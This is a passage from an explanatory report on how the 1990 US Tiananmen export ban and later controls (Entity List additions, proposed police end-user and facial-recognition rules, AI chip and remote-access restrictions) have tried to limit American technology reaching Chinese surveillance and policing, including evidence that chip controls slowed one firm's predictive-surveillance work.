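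By the time of the detentions in Xinjiang, Chinese suppliers had improved. Engineers there said the authorities favored Chinese hardware but found foreign software irreplaceable because it performed well and worked with existing systems that ran on American products. The need for compatibility came partly from the earlier sales, and police who had started with other suppliers might not have had it.

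American sales slowed considerably from 2019, and Chinese companies have since built on the American technology and in some cases replaced it. The Jamestown Foundation's *Xinjiang Security Expo Reflects the Limits of U.S. Sanctions* describes GTXD, a Chinese firm that sells forensic DNA-testing equipment and supports policing in Xinjiang. One supplier is weak evidence, and its existence does not show that police could have bought comparable equipment from a Chinese company when they were buying Thermo Fisher's sequencers.

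## How has the ban been used as a model for controls on AI surveillance?

The DNA sequencers that Thermo Fisher sold to police in Xinjiang were also cited in Congress as an example of technology the ban did not cover. In *Rule by Fear*, Sophie Richardson (2019), then the China director of Human Rights Watch, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the American response to Tiananmen had been "strong and principled", but that the sanctions had since eroded and no longer matched the technology that Chinese police used. American companies could lawfully sell the police sequencers even though they could not sell them handcuffs.

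Richardson wanted new export controls on technology used for abuses, more Chinese companies on the existing blacklists, and sanctions on the individuals responsible. She did not ask the senators to add sequencers to the old list. She saw the ban as proof that Congress had once acted firmly, but also as an example of a control that nobody had kept up to date.

### The House tries to amend the 1990 act

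Six months later the House voted to change the 1990 act itself. It passed a bill on the Uyghurs by 407 to 1 on 3 December 2019, according to Eckert's *Uyghur Human Rights Policy Act Passes U.S. House in 407-1 Vote* (2019). Under the House text, the U.S. Congress' *UIGHUR Act of 2019* (2019), a president who wanted to lift the 1990 act's suspensions because of political reform in China would also have had to report progress on ending mass internment in Xinjiang, including "the intrusive system of high-tech surveillance and policing". But the House left the national-interest waiver unchanged, so a president could have used it to lift the suspensions without meeting the new condition.

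The bill's export controls were more ambitious. The president would have had 120 days to identify products that gave the Chinese government "a critical capability" to suppress privacy, freedom of movement and other basic rights. The House listed the relevant functions, such as intercepting communications, tracking people's location, monitoring social media, and identifying people by face, voice or other biometric traits. These products would have gone onto the Commerce Control List, and exporters would have needed a license to send them to China.

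The House version of the Uyghur Human Rights Policy Act would have added two things that Congress left out in 1990, a deadline for updating the list of controlled items and a test for what belongs on it. Its licensing rule was less strict. Officials would have denied licenses by default but could have made exceptions in particular cases, whereas Section 902 does not let them approve any. The version that became law in June 2020 did not include the export controls.

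### Similar requests on other grounds

Others have asked for much the same controls without basing their case on the 1990 act. In May 2018, Senator Marco Rubio and Representative Chris Smith, who led the Congressional-Executive Commission on China, asked the commerce secretary about sales of "surveillance and crime control technology" to Chinese police, according to the commission's *Chairs Ask Commerce Secretary Ross About Sale of Surveillance Technology* (2018). Their wording was close to the act's. That September they asked the Commerce Department to put organizations involved in the Xinjiang crackdown on the Entity List. The Southeast Missourian's *US lawmakers urge export restrictions targeting Xinjiang* noted that nobody on the list then had an explicit, direct link to the repression in Xinjiang.

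IBM joined in two years later, asking for limits on exporting the kind of facial recognition most likely to be used for mass surveillance or racial profiling (Shepardson 2020, *IBM Says U.S. Should Adopt New Export Controls on Facial Recognition Systems*). IBM had stopped selling general-purpose facial recognition three months earlier, so the controls would have had little effect on its business.

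In *US Commerce Department Steps Up To Protect Human Rights*, Jennifer Brody (2024) called for controls on every technology that can identify people in a crowd by bodily traits such as their eyes, voice or gait. Brody, who worked at the democracy group Freedom House, did not mention the Tiananmen ban.

A control modeled on Section 902 would ban sales to every buyer in one country. Most of these advocates instead wanted controls aimed at abusive buyers or uses, which would let harmless sales continue and could also apply in countries such as Russia.

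### What each repair covers

Officials have mostly worked on the ban's gaps one at a time. The table shows the main measures as they stood in late 2026.

| Measure | Gap it addresses | Main justification | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity List additions over Xinjiang, from October 2019 | Ordinary products going to known abusers | Human rights | In force |
| Wider human rights review, October 2020 | Products that need a license for reasons other than crime control | Human rights | In force |
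| AI chip controls, October 2022 and October 2023 | Computing power | National security | Partly relaxed |
| Facial-recognition entries, July 2024 | No crime-control entry for face recognition | Human rights | Proposed |
| Police end-user control, July 2024 | Everyday listed products going to police | Human rights | Proposed |
| US-person control, July 2024 | Services and expertise | Human rights and national security | Proposed |
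| Remote-access rule, November 2026 | Rented AI chips | National security | Issued |

The Entity List can stop the sale of an ordinary server, because the license requirement depends on who is buying. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) says it had added 103 organizations for human rights reasons by July of that year. But officials have to list each organization by name, and a listed buyer can buy through someone else. The Congressional-Executive Commission on China's *Chairs Seek Export Controls on Technology Used for Mass Biometric Data* reports that buyers in Xinjiang were still getting equipment made by Thermo Fisher and another American company. The commission's leaders concluded that neither export controls nor the companies' own safeguards had stopped China from using American technology in mass DNA collection.

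The October 2020 rule, which extended human rights review to products controlled for other reasons, does not affect equipment that exporters can send to China without a license.

The bureau's police end-user control, proposed in July 2024, would have gone much further. Exporters would have needed a license to send anything on the Commerce Control List to police and other security bodies in countries under an American arms embargo, which include China. The rule would have covered many everyday computers and network devices that are on the list but can usually go to China without a license. The bureau defined security bodies to include anyone with authority to "arrest, detain, monitor, search, or use force", from a ministry down to a city police station. The definition also included private contractors doing the same work and could include genomic data centers, forensic laboratories and labor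 camps, but it excluded civilian fire and ambulance services.

Officials would have reviewed each application and presumed denial if they saw an unacceptable risk of human rights abuse. The requirement applied only if the exporter knew the product was meant for such a body, though the export regulations count awareness of a high probability as knowledge. A company selling through a Chinese distributor could still plausibly say it did not know. This is a serious weakness because Chinese police often bought through resellers.

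The US-person control dealt with help that involves no American product. An American engineer who advises a foreign police force on its Chinese-made cameras exports no goods, so a list of controlled goods cannot stop the work. Washington had restricted Americans' help with weapons of mass destruction since the 1990s, and it extended the restrictions to help for foreign military intelligence in January 2021. In December 2022 Congress authorized the bureau to cover civilian security and intelligence services too. The 2024 proposal would have applied this power only to police bodies that the bureau had marked on the Entity List, so an unlisted city police force could still have hired the engineer.

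### Would listing facial recognition have triggered the ban?

The facial-recognition proposal would have tested how well the 1990 design can adapt. The bureau wanted to add "facial recognition systems" to entry 3A981, the crime-control entry that already covers fingerprint matching systems, and to add the software to a related entry, 3D980. Section 902 would then have barred sales of both to China, and Congress would not have needed to pass a new law.

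The fingerprint company Cogent once complained about the restrictions on sales to China and asked the Bureau of Industry and Security to remove fingerprint systems from the crime-control list.

The inference is sound for complete systems, as long as officials keep applying the ban to licenses issued under the 2018 export law. It is weaker for software sold by itself, which the 1990 act may not cover. Companies sell a good deal of face recognition as software, so an exporter would have had reason to argue that the act did not apply, though the bureau would probably have refused the license anyway under its general policy of denial for China.

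The proposed entry was also too broad, which would have mattered most for exports to China. The bureau said it was targeting systems specially designed for mass surveillance and crowd scanning, but its draft covered "facial recognition systems", excluding only products that just detect a face or check an authorized user, such as phone locks. For most countries, this would have meant extra paperwork, since officials could still approve a harmless sale. But Section 902 would have required them to refuse a sale to a Chinese airport as well as one to a riot squad, unless the president issued a waiver. The bureau did not discuss this effect when it explained the proposal.

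Nobody has put this to the test, because the bureau had not adopted the proposal by late August 2026.

### The 2026 measures and national security

On 25 August 2026, a bipartisan group of lawmakers led by Senators Ron Wyden and John Cornyn sent a letter asking the Trump administration to complete the rules on civilian security agencies that Congress had authorized in 2022, according to The Straits Times' *US lawmakers urge Trump to ban Americans from aiding Chinese security agencies* (2026). They complained that many foreign intelligence agencies could still legally hire American consultants and buy advanced American surveillance and AI technology.

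The senators wanted to close much the same gap as the 2024 proposal, but they mainly warned that foreign agencies could use this help "to target Americans". Their warning followed a 2019 Reuters report that the United Arab Emirates had hired more than a dozen former American intelligence operatives to hack dissidents, journalists and Americans.

Efforts to control cloud computing followed a similar course. Burke and colleagues reported in October 2025 that four attempts in Congress to restrict China's remote use of American AI chips had failed in about a year, amid heavy industry lobbying. In April 2026, the Campaign for Uyghurs, an advocacy group, complained that export controls had failed to deal with cloud services used in the surveillance of Xinjiang.

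The Commerce Department then issued a rule on 16 November 2026 to stop Chinese AI firms and other restricted organizations from using advanced American chips remotely, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). The committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, welcomed the rule as a way to protect "America's lead in the AI race" but did not mention police or surveillance.

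That justification affects how well the rule can protect people under surveillance. A rule about advanced chips may stop a company from training a large model to predict dissent, but it does little to stop a police bureau from renting ordinary storage and a database, which is closer to what the systems in Xinjiang ran on.

National-security controls are also easier to trade away. In 2026 the administration allowed Nvidia to sell some advanced AI chips to vetted Chinese customers, a decision that members of both parties criticized. It did not have to tell Congress that the sales served the national interest, a step the Tiananmen ban requires before the government can license exports of handcuffs to China.

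### Did chip controls slow predictive policing?

The best evidence that American controls have hindered Chinese surveillance comes from a leak, though some accounts link it to the wrong company. A summary on the website AI Directory, citing a New York Times story, says the controls held back Huadi, the military contractor that worked with IBM on the Golden Shield. That story was probably Barnes's *China Aims A.I. at Predicting Who Could Pose a Political Risk* (2026), which covers new research on a different Chinese company that struggled to develop predictive surveillance under American restrictions.

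The research appears to be by two Vanderbilt University professors, and it concerns a different company, Geedge Networks. Geedge sells a commercial version of the Great Firewall, China's internet censorship system. The summary seems to have mixed up this research with the Associated Press (2025) investigation, which concerned Huadi.

*China's Surveillance Moves Overseas* (Benson and Goldstein, 2026) examines internal Geedge documents that appeared online in 2025. The company's researchers were exploring whether large language models could combine people's location histories, social ties and browsing into profiles of anyone deemed "harmful", and predict what those people would do next. This takes a lot of computing power, and in documents from 2024 the researchers discussed "GPU limitations", a shortage of the chips used for AI. They then turned toward older methods built on fixed databases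 of facts and relationships, and looked for ways to get more out of the Nvidia A800 chips they already had.

Professors Benson and Goldstein conclude that Geedge's progress "appears to have slowed", and they credit two rounds of chip controls. The October 2022 controls blocked Nvidia's best chips, and Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, slower versions designed to stay within the limits. The October 2023 controls blocked those too. Benson and Goldstein do not credit the Tiananmen ban or the crime-control list.

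The timing of the shortage is consistent with the controls having contributed to it, and there is firsthand evidence of the shortage in complaints from Geedge's own researchers. But the documents cover only one company and stop in 2024. Demand for AI chips was also surging in China as firms such as Alibaba and Tencent built their own models, so Geedge might have struggled to get enough chips even with looser controls. Benson and Goldstein favor stricter controls but expect China to find workarounds, and they claim only that the controls buy time.

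### Objections to a wider ban

Adding facial recognition to the control list now would probably take little away from Chinese police, because Chinese companies can supply much of what a wider ban would withhold. Cogent made a similar argument about fingerprint systems, saying that foreign alternatives made American restrictions unlikely to push China to improve its human rights record. The argument is stronger for face recognition today. In a joint comment supporting the Commerce Department's proposal, Human Rights Watch (2024) and nine other groups noted that the Chinese authorities already use systems from companies including the Chinese firm SenseTime to identify and profile Uyghurs.

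Geedge's trouble suggests that advanced chips are harder to replace. So the controls most likely to slow surveillance are those on chips, a general-purpose product, because China can make the technology covered by controls specifically on surveillance. Rubio and Smith had a different reason for acting, which applies even if China can buy elsewhere. They wrote that American companies "should not be assisting in the expansion of China's systems for surveillance". A ban can end American involvement without changing what the police can do, but supporters who defend it on those grounds should not promise that it will protect anyone in Xinjiang.

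Exporters worry more about the effect on ordinary trade. In *Advanced Surveillance Systems and Other Items of Human Rights Concern* (2020), the Bureau of Industry and Security asked the public about controls on facial recognition and other biometric systems, and received 22 comments. Eleven favored controls based on the buyer or the use instead of a longer list of products. Exporters said that the products were already widespread, that lists would soon be out of date, and that broad controls could damage American technology companies. Some commenters cited ordinary uses, such as airport security and cars that recognize their owners.

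The bureau met part of this objection by exempting products that only verify an authorized user. It also expected the whole 2024 proposal to produce fewer than 200 license applications, a small number for a rule covering police forces in every embargoed country. That estimate leaves out the cost of checking customers and the sales that companies would abandon. The exporters preferred a rule about buyers, which spares the carmaker but depends on companies finding out who their customers are.

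The facial-recognition controls would also have been unilateral, as the bureau acknowledged, so foreign competitors could have taken sales that American firms gave up. The 2019 House bill tried to address this by making it American policy to seek matching controls through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate their export rules. Human Rights Watch and its partners likewise urged Washington to get other governments to copy the rules proposed in 2024, which will be difficult while the United States has not adopted them itself.
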